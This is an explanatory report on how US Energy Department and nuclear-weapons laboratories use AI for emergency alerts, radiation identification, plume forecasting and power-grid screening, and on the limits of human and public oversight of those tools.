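# How nuclear-weapons laboratories and energy agencies use AI, and who oversees it

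## The agencies, the laboratories and the kinds of AI they use

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds basic research in physics and biology, works on power grids and reactors, and designs and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Much of this work happens at its 17 national laboratories. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), DOE and its predecessors have sponsored research in the mathematics and computing behind artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. Using AI across so many kinds of work is more recent. The strategy's examples include searching old environmental reviews, guarding laboratory sites and designing parts for the nuclear enterprise.

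### Who builds, carries and controls the warheads

Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress established in 2000, is responsible for warheads. NNSA also works against the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies, and supplies reactors and fuel to the Navy. The Department of Defense develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry the warheads, and sets the military requirements for the warheads, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research body. Since September 2025, the department has also used the name Department of War.

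A fault in an AI tool at a laboratory could leave a warhead less reliable than its designers believe, but it could not launch one, because only the President can order the use of a nuclear weapon.

Three laboratories design US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, have historically designed the nuclear part of every US warhead. Sandia, with sites in both states, designs the non-nuclear components and fits the finished warhead to the missile or aircraft. The three laboratories, four production plants and a test site in Nevada make up what officials call the nuclear security enterprise.

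The government owns all eight sites, but contractors run them. Triad National Security, a consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California, operates Los Alamos, which had about 12,800 permanent employees in the Congressional Research Service count. A group that includes Bechtel and the University of California runs Livermore (8,600 employees), and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia (14,200). NNSA put its whole workforce, federal and contractor, at 62,465 in fiscal year 2023. Only about 2,000 of those workers were federal employees, whose number Congress caps. Most of the people who build and use AI tools at these sites therefore work for contractors, and comparatively few officials oversee them.

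The latest budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), updated in July. NNSA asked for $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, including pay for 1,992 full-time federal staff. Of the total, $27.44 billion would go to warheads and the plants that make them, and $2.39 billion to non-proliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. The request is 29% above the regular 2026 appropriation of $25.40 billion, but a separate 2025 law gave NNSA another $3.89 billion, most of it for use in 2026. Counting that money, NNSA put the increase at 12% in its testimony to Senate appropriators. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed $27.07 billion.

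Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories have judged the condition of warheads through simulation, smaller experiments and inspection. With seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once, NNSA finds AI attractive partly because it could shorten simulations and design cycles.

### Four kinds of AI

The same few types of system recur across DOE's work, and they fail in different ways.

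An alerting system watches a stream of data, such as camera images or sensor readings, and notifies a person when something looks abnormal or matches a pattern the system has learned. The Department of Energy strategy's examples include security systems that detect, track and classify physical threats at the national laboratories. Missed events and false alarms both matter, but tuning a system to reduce one usually increases the other.

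A surrogate model learns from the inputs and results of many runs of a slow physics simulation, then estimates the results for new inputs in a fraction of the time. NNSA uses such models to speed up simulations of the stockpile, according to the Department of Energy's web page *AI*. Staff can test a surrogate by running the full simulation on a sample of cases and comparing the results. A surrogate may produce a plausible but wrong number for cases unlike those it learned from.

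Language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions, summarise and draft. DOE lists such tools for its intelligence and counterintelligence analysts. Developers can also connect a language model to other software so that it carries out a series of steps by itself, and this is called an agent. A draft is harder to evaluate than a surrogate's estimate because there is often no single correct text to compare it with.

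Generative design tools take requirements, such as a weight limit and the loads a part must bear, and propose many candidate designs, which engineers or simulations then score. DOE names the engineering of "high-consequence systems", including those of the nuclear enterprise, as a use for these tools. A design can meet every written requirement and still fail because the engineers forgot to include one.

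DOE's lists include some tools that are not running, because the strategy covers planned tools as well as those in use. The types of AI also overlap in practice. A design tool may run a surrogate model thousands of times to score candidate designs, with an agent managing the runs.

### What the human does

DOE often promises that people will stay "in the loop" of its AI systems. The phrase covers at least three different jobs.

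Sometimes an expert checks a single AI output, such as a draft safety analysis, for errors. A careful reader can catch a wrong number but is less likely to notice a hazard that the draft leaves out, and a thorough check may take nearly as long as writing the analysis from scratch.

When people choose among an AI's outputs, the AI has already discarded most of the possibilities. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of research goals from February 2026, proposes that AI agents invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and "deliver only the best options to scientists for review". The scientists would make the final choice, but they would never see a good method that the agents had ranked low.

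The third job is deciding on an action. In a radiological emergency, an official may have an AI estimate of the risk and must decide whether to send a team or evacuate people. DOE wants "auditable human-approval workflows" for these decisions, in which a person approves the step and the system records the approval. The official may have no time to check the estimate independently, and some actions are hard to reverse. A President deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would be in the same position, with far more at stake.

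The term "human in the loop" does not by itself specify which of these jobs a person has. DOE uses it for reactor licensing, factory control and warhead production.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE's largest AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy runs the programme within DOE, and the President's science adviser leads it across the government.

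Its central part is the American Science and Security Platform. The Secretary is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services to federal, commercial and open datasets, and to add foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences. AI agents would explore designs and evaluate experiments, and robotic laboratories would carry out some of the experiments. The results could then be used to improve the models. Security rules, including those on classified information, apply throughout.

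The order gave DOE 60 days to name at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to identify the first data and models, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. The Secretary must also report to the President within a year and annually after that. The report must cover, among other things, the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The order does not require the Secretary to report errors or safety incidents, or to publish the report.

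The Department of Energy (DOE) set out 26 challenges in February 2026. Many are civilian, such as grid planning, fusion and the clean-up of nuclear waste. Eight concern nuclear security, and for each of these DOE describes a system it hopes to build, not one that already works.

| Subject of the challenge | What the AI would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Materials for warheads | Link design, robotic testing and qualification | Review the best options; approve qualification |
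| Nuclear emergencies | Combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence into risk estimates | Approve actions, with a record |
| Historic nuclear data | Turn eight decades of paper records into searchable data | Unspecified, beyond "quality assurance" |
| Experiments at NNSA facilities | Schedule experiments and steer them as they run | Work through approval gates |
| Warhead design and production | Adjust designs and manufacturing together | Stay "in the loop"; the task is unspecified |
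| Proliferation | Find suspicious patterns in satellite images and other data | Analyse evidence packages with confidence scores |
| Safety reviews and paperwork | Draft safety analyses and work plans | Provide expert oversight |
| Tracing nuclear material | Infer the origin of samples and debris | Provide expert oversight |

DOE wants to cut the time between detecting a nuclear threat and responding to it from days to hours, and to cut planning and documentation time at hazardous facilities by more than half. These ambitious targets are reasons to fund the work, but they are little evidence that it will succeed.

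DOE announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* (2026), and opened a $293 million competition for research teams in March 2026. The White House made the programme government-wide at a summit on 22 July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put the combined commitments above $5 billion, from more than 15 agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 20 agencies. The newcomers include NASA, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Health and Human Services, Transportation and the Interior. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) also lists the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute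 of Standards and Technology, the federal body for measurement and technical standards.

The Department of War also joined, and it expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. The list of challenges grew to 33 at the same time. According to FedScoop, a new one involves using AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. The $5 billion consists of commitments, some for future years, and the original order's main spending provisions depend on what Congress appropriates.

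The July expansion also launched the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computing across the laboratories. The first round of funding gave 342 organisations, including universities and companies, access to it. The programme had 297 projects by 8 October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced $159 million for 12 of the larger ones.

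Private companies supply much of the technology. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among its collaborators. FedScoop reported in *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in the first group of collaborators but was no longer listed by March 2026, after a dispute with the Department of Defense and a government-wide ban on its products. The website describes the programme as "AI for discovery, not automation". That is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which calls for AI agents to "automate research workflows", or with the plan to automate safety analyses.

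DOE has recently started using "Super Intelligence (SI)", including in its October announcement, for what earlier releases would have called AI. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines the term as a broad area of technology that includes machines able to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which would cover a simple alerting system. Researchers, by contrast, usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. The DOE page still uses "AI" in places, as in "AI testbeds" and the "global AI race".

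### What outsiders can know

Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the institutions that build or buy them. DOE publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses, and its 2025 strategy describes a selection of them. Budget papers show which programmes are growing, though the accounts in the Congressional Research Service brief do not list AI spending separately. Testimony and interviews add some detail, often about what AI may do in future. Savannah River National Laboratory director Johney Green told reporters at the July summit that AI models will help scientists understand the gases that escape when a plant turns nuclear waste into glass. That is a sensible use, but GovCIO Media reports no measurement of how well the models do it.

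Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, are more independent. In July 2026, GAO (2026) found that NNSA had no plans to update its assessments of its scientific facilities, although its priorities had changed, and had not finished analysing its scientific staffing needs. The findings are relevant to whether the laboratories will have the experiments and experts to check an AI model's output, but they are not based on tests of any model.

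Much of what an outsider would need to test NNSA's surrogate models is classified. The records that make NNSA's data valuable include classified experiments and past weapon tests, so a surrogate model trained on them is likely to be classified too. The Department of Energy's national security page says that surrogate models are "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations, but it gives no figure for the speedup or the error and does not identify the simulations.

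The Senate Armed Services Committee has directed NNSA to brief the congressional defence committees on how it uses AI to design weapons and maintain the stockpile. Such briefings can cover classified work, so the public may never learn what NNSA tells the committees.

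## AI alerts and forecasts in emergency response

Since January 2025, DOE has used software from the company Dataminr that scans public information for signs of breaking events, to learn of incidents around NNSA sites and other DOE locations. Most of what the public knows about this comes from one entry in DOE's annual inventory of AI uses, which FedScoop quoted in *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. Other AI tools, most of them still in research, identify radioactive isotopes or forecast where airborne radioactive material will travel.

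### From a public post to an alert

DOE has not disclosed which Dataminr product it uses or how it has configured the product. Dataminr's product for government customers is First Alert, and the company's brochures and other agencies' purchases show roughly how the service works.

Dataminr's software first collects public material. It drew on more than 200,000 sources, including Twitter, Reddit, audio transmissions and internet-connected sensors, according to a federal purchase notice reposted by SAM Daily (2023). A year later, Dataminr (2024) put the number at over 1 million in a brochure for the National Guard. The company processes more than 43 terabytes of public data a day, according to *Emergency Management*, its web page for prospective customers. More sources don't necessarily mean better coverage of a remote nuclear site, which may have few neighbours to post about what they see.

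DOE describes the technique as natural language processing, software that extracts information from ordinary text. Suppose someone posts "big smoke behind the lab, roads closed". The software has to classify the post as a possible fire, link "the lab" to a real place, and compare both with the alerts the customer requested. Any of these steps can go wrong; for example, the post might describe a training drill or a different laboratory.

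Dataminr claims on its page for police customers, *Law Enforcement*, that it checks a first signal against other evidence by automatically searching for matching text, images, video and sensor data.

The customer then receives a short message with a time, a place and a type of source. Sample alerts from Dataminr (2024) cover a snowstorm in Buffalo, New York, in November 2022. The first, at 9:19 a.m., relayed a National Weather Service forecast of up to four feet of snow. An alert about an hour later relayed a reporter's tweet that the governor had put the National Guard on standby. Another sample alert, about tornado damage in Little Rock, Arkansas, was based on a local person's social media post. The type of source matters because an emergency officer would reasonably trust the weather service more than an unknown bystander.

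The Pentagon awarded Dataminr a five-year, $318 million contract in August 2026 and required the company to deliver alerts by email, web, mobile and direct links to other software, DefenseScoop reported.

The company launched a more ambitious version, First Alert Advanced, the same month. According to Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr launches First Alert Advanced*, this version uses AI agents to corroborate an event, describes the likely effect on the customer's organisation and makes predictions. An officer can often check a report of a fire with a phone call, but checking a prediction of how the fire will affect a plutonium facility would take much more work. It is not publicly known whether DOE uses this version.

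### Who receives the alert, and what DOE says it replaces

FedScoop's account of the inventory doesn't identify who receives DOE's alerts. The department's rules for the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), the NNSA specialists who respond to nuclear and radiological incidents, suggest that a serious alert would go to the headquarters Watch Office. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order of 5 August, that office receives notifications from sites about releases or losses of radioactive material that could affect areas beyond the site. The NEST Director then decides whether to alert, mobilise and deploy the team. The Director may depart from normal procedures to save lives but must record the reasons within 24 hours.

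The order does not mention Dataminr or AI. If the Watch Office received an alert about smoke near a site, the sensible next step would be to call the site. A false alert would then take up some staff time, and a person would still have to approve any deployment.

DOE's explanation of the tool is harder to interpret. The department wrote in the inventory that the AI works "in place of a large team that would be required for coding and development". That team would have produced "emergency services facilitation". This sounds more like programmers DOE avoided hiring than emergency staff it dismissed. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University's business school, told FedScoop that the tool appears to substitute for federal employees "building and staffing a comparable in-house system". On that reading, the team would have included people to monitor events as well as programmers.

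DOE gave no information in the inventory about how it reduces the risks of using Dataminr, and it did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. This gap doesn't prove that the department took no precautions. The inventory's questions about testing, monitoring and human failsafes apply to uses that an agency designates as high-impact, and whether Dataminr belongs in that category depends on White House rules. DOE designated 29 of its 340 reported uses as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which treats a blank answer as "not stated" rather than "no".

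The inventory is also incomplete because civilian agencies do not have to report national-security uses (Government Executive, 2026). NNSA may therefore have other emergency tools that the public can't see.

### Why most alerts could be false

Dataminr's error rates around DOE sites are not public, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why they matter. Suppose the software examines 10,000 messages a day, and 5 of them report separate, genuine incidents. If it detects 99% of those incidents and wrongly raises an alert for 1% of the other messages, it will raise about 105 alerts a day, of which about 100 will be false.

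- Real alerts: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 a day
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95 a day
- Share of alerts that are real: 4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 99.95) = 4.7%

Because genuine incidents are so rare, a system that is 99% accurate would be wrong in about 95% of its alerts. If five of 10,000 messages reported genuine incidents, the system would correctly flag about five messages and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,995.

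There are two obvious remedies. DOE could hold back each alert until a second source confirms it, or have a person screen the alerts. Suppose that a second source confirms 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, while a trained person passes 98% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. If their errors are unrelated, the results look like this:

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
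|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 4.95 | 99.95 | 5% |
| Software and second source | 4.46 | 5.00 | 47% |
| Software and human screen | 4.85 | 5.00 | 49% |
| Software, second source and human screen | 4.37 | 0.25 | 95% |

Both remedies have drawbacks. The software alone misses one genuine incident every 20 days. With the second-source rule, it misses about one every two days, and alerts for the others arrive later because the system waits for confirmation. At three minutes each, screening 105 alerts a day would take a person more than five hours. Applying the second-source rule first would leave nine or ten alerts, which would take about half an hour to check.

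The second source also has to be independent. Fifty accounts repeating the same rumour add almost no evidence beyond the first post. If repetition "confirmed" half of the false alerts instead of 5%, only about 8% of the alerts that got through would be real.

The rarer the emergency, the larger the share of alerts that are false. If a genuine incident occurred once every ten days and nothing else changed, only about one alert in 1,000 from the software alone would be real. A radiological release would be rarer still. DOE may accept many false alerts to catch one, but then it needs enough people to handle them.

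### Identifying radioactive material

Once responders suspect that radioactive material is involved, they need to identify it. NNSA already gathers evidence for this through its Radiological Response Data Portal, which is more than 15 years old. The portal collects sensor readings and displays them for federal, state and local officials, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing nuclear emergency response*. The fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems, put $3.8 million into improving the portal's mapping, data sharing and cybersecurity. The fund's description of the project doesn't mention AI.

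Most of the AI research is about interpreting radiation readings. Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum, and software can match the peaks in the spectrum to known isotopes. This works well when the signal is strong and the detector has plenty of time. But a vehicle searching a city may pass a source in seconds, and concrete, soil and rain change the background radiation.

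In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried to identify radioisotopes from how the detector's readings changed during the vehicle's brief passage. They divided the readings into short intervals, for example six of one second each, and stacked the resulting spectra into an image. Neural networks of the kind that recognise objects in photographs then classified the image as ordinary background or one of 24 types of source.

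The team tested the networks on simulated searches from a dataset that three DOE laboratories built with Louisiana State University. The dataset has 300 drives for training and 300 for testing, each about an hour long. The sources include medical and industrial isotopes, uranium and plutonium. The researchers compared the networks with an older statistical method, non-negative matrix factorisation. This method represents a spectrum as a sum of learned background patterns and tests whether adding the pattern of a known source improves the fit.

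At less than one false alarm per hour, the best network detected 43.3% of the sources, compared with 41.5% for the older method. It both detected and correctly identified 29.5%, compared with 26.3%. These percentages are low partly because the dataset's creators made the sources weak enough that existing methods would find only about half of them at one false alarm every eight hours. The percentages don't measure how often a real team would find a real source.

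The network did slightly better than the older method, but it did worse when Bachleda and colleagues allowed fewer false alarms. This is a serious limitation for search teams, because one false alarm an hour means up to eight in a working day, and most days there is no dangerous source to find.

An earlier benchmark was less favourable to AI. *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025) found that a statistical method using the whole spectrum was better than machine learning at identifying isotopes in all three simulated settings, and at estimating how much of the signal came from each isotope. The researchers still considered machine learning a good alternative for identification when measurement conditions are uncertain. Conditions could well be uncertain in an emergency, where responders may not know what lies between the detector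 and the source.

Both comparisons used simulated spectra, and neither tested the equipment that NEST carries. Realistic data are hard to obtain because field measurements are expensive, safety rules limit them, and researchers often can't be sure of the correct label for each measurement. *AI-Enhanced Radiation Classification in ROS* (2026) contributes a dataset of spectra from only seven isotopes, which leaves the problem unsolved.

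### Forecasting where airborne material will travel

Lawrence Livermore already runs an operational forecasting service, the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC). It works out where hazardous material is in the air and predicts where it will go, whether the cause is a reactor accident, a train derailment or a wildfire at a weapons laboratory (Popular Science, *Inside the little-known group that knows where toxic clouds will blow*). NARAC is the main provider of radiological and nuclear plume modelling to the federal centre that coordinates such forecasts, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024).

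The National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC) combines weather observations and forecasts with terrain and population data, then runs a physics model of the wind and the material it carries. Emergency officials can request a forecast through a web browser, and the simulations can run automatically without AI. Automated simulations take minutes, and staff provide quality assurance and more detailed analysis, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Assessments and Consequence Management*.

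Livermore's researchers are developing surrogate models for harder cases, such as plumes in cities, where buildings block, split and redirect the flow. A physics model detailed enough to include the buildings can take hours to run. *Spatiotemporal Predictions of Toxic Urban Plumes Using Deep Learning* (Wang, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2024) describes ST-GasNet, a model that predicts the rest of a plume's movement from its early movement. It runs in a few minutes, according to insideHPC's *LLNL deep learning model predicts toxic plume movement* (2025). Since NARAC can already produce simpler forecasts in minutes, the main benefit would be street-level detail at a similar speed.

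The researchers trained the model on simulations of an area two kilometres square, divided into four-metre cells. In each simulation, a five-minute release began at ground level in the centre. The model learned from 50 snapshots covering half an hour. When it also had wind information, it predicted test plumes with at least 90% accuracy.

The result is promising, but Wang and colleagues simplified the task in ways that matter in an emergency. They classed each cell only as "contaminated" or "not contaminated", so the forecast gives the material's location but not the amount, and an official deciding whether to evacuate a street needs an estimate of the dose. The early snapshots came from a simulation and included the state of every cell, while responders may have readings from only a few places. The test plumes came from the same physics code as the training plumes, so the 90% figure measures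 agreement with that code, and any error in the code would pass into the surrogate undetected.

A related Livermore project extends plume prediction to three dimensions. *A Staged Deep Learning Approach to Spatial Refinement* (Fernández-Godino, Chung and colleagues, 2024) notes that high-resolution 3D simulations are too slow for a rapid response. The team's method therefore works in two stages, which Fernández-Godino (2025) described at a conference. One model predicts how a coarse version of the plume will develop, and another fills in the detail.

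Fernández-Godino, Lucas and colleagues found that the method's predictions for a tracer gas agreed closely with simulations from a validated physics code, and they concluded that the method can reliably predict how such a gas disperses. They also had some experimental data, but they acknowledged that the field measurements were too coarse in time for much direct comparison. The evidence for reliability therefore still comes mostly from other simulations.

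Even a perfect plume model will produce wrong results if the wind forecast is wrong. Forecasters therefore run many versions of the weather, but simulating a plume for each one takes time. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory poster *Probabilistic Predictions and Uncertainty Estimation for Radiological and Nuclear Effects Modeling* describes a faster method, in which machine learning selects representative weather cases, learns from the resulting plumes and predicts the others. The researchers needed less than 10% of the cases to predict the amount of material deposited and the extent of contamination in the rest. The poster presents this as a new capability for NARAC's assessments but does not say that NARAC uses it routinely. Officials might find a quick range of possible outcomes more useful than one very detailed map.

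NNSA also plans to use AI for wildfires, which threaten several nuclear sites. The National Guard sends it fire intelligence through FireGuard, and analysts currently map the fires by hand. Machine learning would trace the edges of a fire automatically and analysts would verify them, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The $28.4 million project began in December 2025 and also covers other emergency software and AI testing. The fund's description includes no results for the fire mapping yet.

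### How much to rely on the tools

Critics of the Dataminr arrangement worry about losing human expertise. Dia Adams, who chairs the board of a think tank called The AI Table, told FedScoop that replacing experts in emergency services risks unclear decisions, biased data and weaker oversight. She called for human involvement, audit trails and tests under rare conditions.

Her point about unclear decisions applies to some decisions more than others. An officer who receives a Dataminr alert can at least see what type of source it came from. If the software wrongly discards a post, the officer sees nothing, and no one can find the mistake later without a record of discarded posts. Isotope identification is somewhat easier to inspect. Bachleda and colleagues cite earlier work in which a neural network relied on the parts of the spectrum containing the isotope's peaks, as a human specialist would.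 This is reassuring for ordinary cases, but it doesn't show how a network would handle an unfamiliar mixture or heavy shielding.

Software is hard to test for rare conditions because there are few examples. DOE could run the public messages from past fires, accidents and false rumours through the software, then measure what it catches and how quickly. Exercises could test plume forecasts in the same way. NEST already holds training and drills, so adding AI tools to them seems feasible.

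Dependence on a vendor is a separate concern. Weymouth warned against relying on an automated system before anyone has established that it works, and said that vendors can bring security and privacy weaknesses. Dependence can begin when a customer needs features that only one vendor offers, and the agency's 2023 purchase notice described several features as unique to Dataminr and essential to its needs. A customer in that position has little leverage over price and would have trouble replacing the service quickly if a social media platform cut off Dataminr's access, especially if the customer had bought the service to avoid building its own team.

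Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, raised a broader objection, telling FedScoop that deferring more and more decisions to AI gives too much power to the companies that build it. This objection seems stronger against systems that recommend actions than against a service that reports a fire. Dataminr's new predictive features would make the objection more relevant.

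The main reply is that such a system is designed to augment experts and not necessarily to replace them, as Weymouth said despite his warnings. DOE's rules support this for deployment, since the NEST Director remains responsible for sending a team. Human review helps more with false alerts than with missed incidents. Staff can reject a false alert if they avoid automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily), but the tool never shows them the incidents it misses. Site managers and contractors must report releases at DOE's own sites whether or not Dataminr finds anything, but there may be no such backup for a wildfire or lorry accident outside those sites.

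## AI in power-grid planning, permits and reactor licensing

Power-grid planners can prepare for rare and dangerous events by simulating each one on a computer model of the grid. DOE's laboratories are building AI models that can simulate many more of these failures than conventional software can. The laboratories are also testing language models on the paperwork that a new power line or reactor needs before construction, such as environmental reviews and licence applications.

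### How planners test a grid

A transmission grid should keep working after it loses any single line or generator. Engineers call this the N-1 standard because a grid with N components must work with N minus one. They test for it using contingency analysis, and several DOE laboratories, including the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), are developing a shared AI platform for this analysis.

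When a line fails, its power shifts immediately to other lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects, the failure can spread. To find the dangerous cases, a planner removes a line from a model of the grid, calculates where the power would flow and checks for overloads. The planner then restores the line and repeats the test with the next one.

The calculation starts from a balance at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect:

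generation − demand = power leaving through the lines

The balance must hold for active power, which does useful work, and for reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and helps maintain the voltage. Both use a line's capacity, so a line that carries active power P and reactive power Q is within its limit S if P² + Q² ≤ S².

Suppose a line has a limit of 100 units and carries 80 units of active power and 50 of reactive power. Its load is √(80² + 50²), or about 94, which is within the limit. If a neighbouring line fails and the flows rise to 90 and 60, the load rises to about 108 and the line is overloaded.

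Software can solve these equations quickly if the generators' outputs are fixed. A harder problem, AC optimal power flow, is to choose the cheapest output for every generator while keeping all generators, voltages and lines within their limits. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

Planners also worry about losing two or more components at once. If two lines bring power into a city, the grid may keep working if either one fails but not if both do. The method in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) therefore accounts for how outages interact as well as their separate effects. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid of 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single-line outages and 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2).

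### What LUMINA's figures mean

LUMINA, a surrogate model from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is meant to make these large searches practical. According to a slide in the Department of Energy's *Advances In AI for Science*, it screens about 42,900 scenarios in five minutes on one graphics processor, while a conventional solver screens about 30 in that time. At those speeds, testing every pair of outages on a 1,000-line grid would take about 58 days with the solver and about 58 minutes with LUMINA, which is fast enough for an operator to use as a storm approaches.

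The slide also gives LUMINA's "outage risk coverage" as more than 99%, against about 0.5% for the solver. Coverage is the share of the total outage probability that the screened scenarios account for, not a measure of accuracy. Suppose a storm could cause any of 50,000 combinations of outages, some much more likely than others. If the 42,900 combinations that LUMINA screens have a combined probability of 99%, its coverage is 99%, even if it gets many of them wrong.

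Coverage also doesn't measure how severe an outage would be. The remaining 1% could include an unlikely combination that would black out a city. DOE's reason for building LUMINA is that slow analysis often leaves out the rare combinations that cause the most severe failures. A measure that counted damage as well as probability would therefore be more useful.

DOE doesn't name the grid it used for the comparison or give the share of dangerous scenarios that LUMINA missed. The main text of Argonne's two 2026 papers on LUMINA doesn't describe this test either, and no outside group appears to have published a check of the figures. Outsiders could test one version of the model, Argonne's *LUMINA-2M*, because it is free to download. It has 2.4 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than a modern language model has. Argonne gives the model's overall training score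 but not how often it misses overloads.

### Where a grid model goes wrong

LUMINA learns from solved examples, each of which includes a grid, the demand on it, and the voltages and generator outputs calculated by a conventional solver. The examples come from OPFData, a public Google DeepMind dataset with 300,000 solved cases for each of ten grids. Jin and colleagues used synthetic data because data from real grids are scarce, and they acknowledge that the synthetic data may leave out some physical conditions. Every case in OPFData also has a solution within the grid's operating limits, while the worst outages may have none.

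A prediction can be close to the solver's answer and still be physically impossible. Jin and colleagues measured violations of the power balance and line limits with a combined score, adjusted for grid size. For a model trained only to match the solver's answers, the score was 0.06 on a 30-bus grid, 0.69 on 118 buses, 15.4 on 500 and 15.6 on 2,000.

The researchers reduced the violations by penalising them during training. They trained one type of network on grids of 30 and 57 buses, then tested it on an unfamiliar 118-bus grid. The network scored 12.26 with ordinary training and 0.91 with the penalties. Argonne also used penalties for LUMINA-2M, but they discourage violations without ruling them out.

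In *LUMINA*, Argonne's other paper on the model, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the model's errors increased when demand was high and at buses with many connections. A heavily loaded grid has the least spare capacity, so a small error there is more likely to hide an overload. The researchers recommend sending such cases to a conventional solver.

*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) describes an outside test of a different model, Microsoft's GridSFM. The researchers compared the model's predictions with a conventional solver's answers on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, one covering the area of Texas and the other the area of South Carolina. They made the comparison before and after giving the model extra training on each grid.

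| Grid and extra training | Median difference in cost from the solver | Median of the largest active-power imbalance at any bus | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texas, none | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas, 100 examples | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| Texas, 1,000 examples | 1.36% | 56.5 MW | 17.9% |
| South Carolina, none | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina, 1,000 examples | 1.08% | 56 MW | 100% |

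The model in the second row has a cost within half a percent of the solver's, but almost a quarter of its predictions would overload a line. An imbalance of 89 megawatts means the predicted power entering some point on the grid doesn't equal the power leaving it, so no real grid could operate that way.

GridSFM was also poor at identifying infeasible scenarios. The solver failed to find a solution for 12 of the 500 South Carolina scenarios. Without extra training, GridSFM flagged all 500 as infeasible, and after training on 1,000 examples it flagged none.

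GridSFM's predictions were more useful as starting guesses for the solver. On the South Carolina grid, guesses from the version with the most training made the solver 1.55 times as fast, not counting the time needed to produce them. A simpler conventional approximation made it 1.48 times as fast, and on the Texas grid it did slightly better than that version of GridSFM. Kemabonta and colleagues concluded that every prediction still needed a solver to become a workable answer.

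These results don't carry over directly to LUMINA, which has a different design and training. Screening is easier than producing a complete operating plan, because a model can misjudge the exact flow on a line and still rank the outages in roughly the right order. But LUMINA's ranking needs its own test, and its speed doesn't show that the ranking is accurate.

### Rechecking the worst cases

Under DOE's approach, LUMINA ranks the scenarios and a physics simulation then checks the highest-risk ones. This division of labour is sensible, but the simulation is still slow. If it handles 30 scenarios in five minutes and LUMINA flags 400, one processor will need more than an hour to check them. An operator with only minutes to decide would need more processors or a much shorter list.

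As with emergency alerts, checking the cases that a model flags doesn't recover the ones it misses. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026), an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute, studied the quick linear formula that operators already use to screen outages for overloads, which is not a neural network. On a test grid of 1,354 buses under stress, the formula missed 97% of a set of outages that each caused an overload.

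Setting a stricter cut-off wouldn't have helped much, since the formula gave most of the dangerous outages a safe score. Manoharan's remedy is to check some outages at random:

1. The quick formula scores every outage.
2. Software picks a random sample, ignoring the scores, and runs the full power-flow calculation on it.
3. The sample shows how often low-scoring outages are really dangerous, and the software uses this to decide which ones it can skip.
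4. The full calculation then covers everything else.

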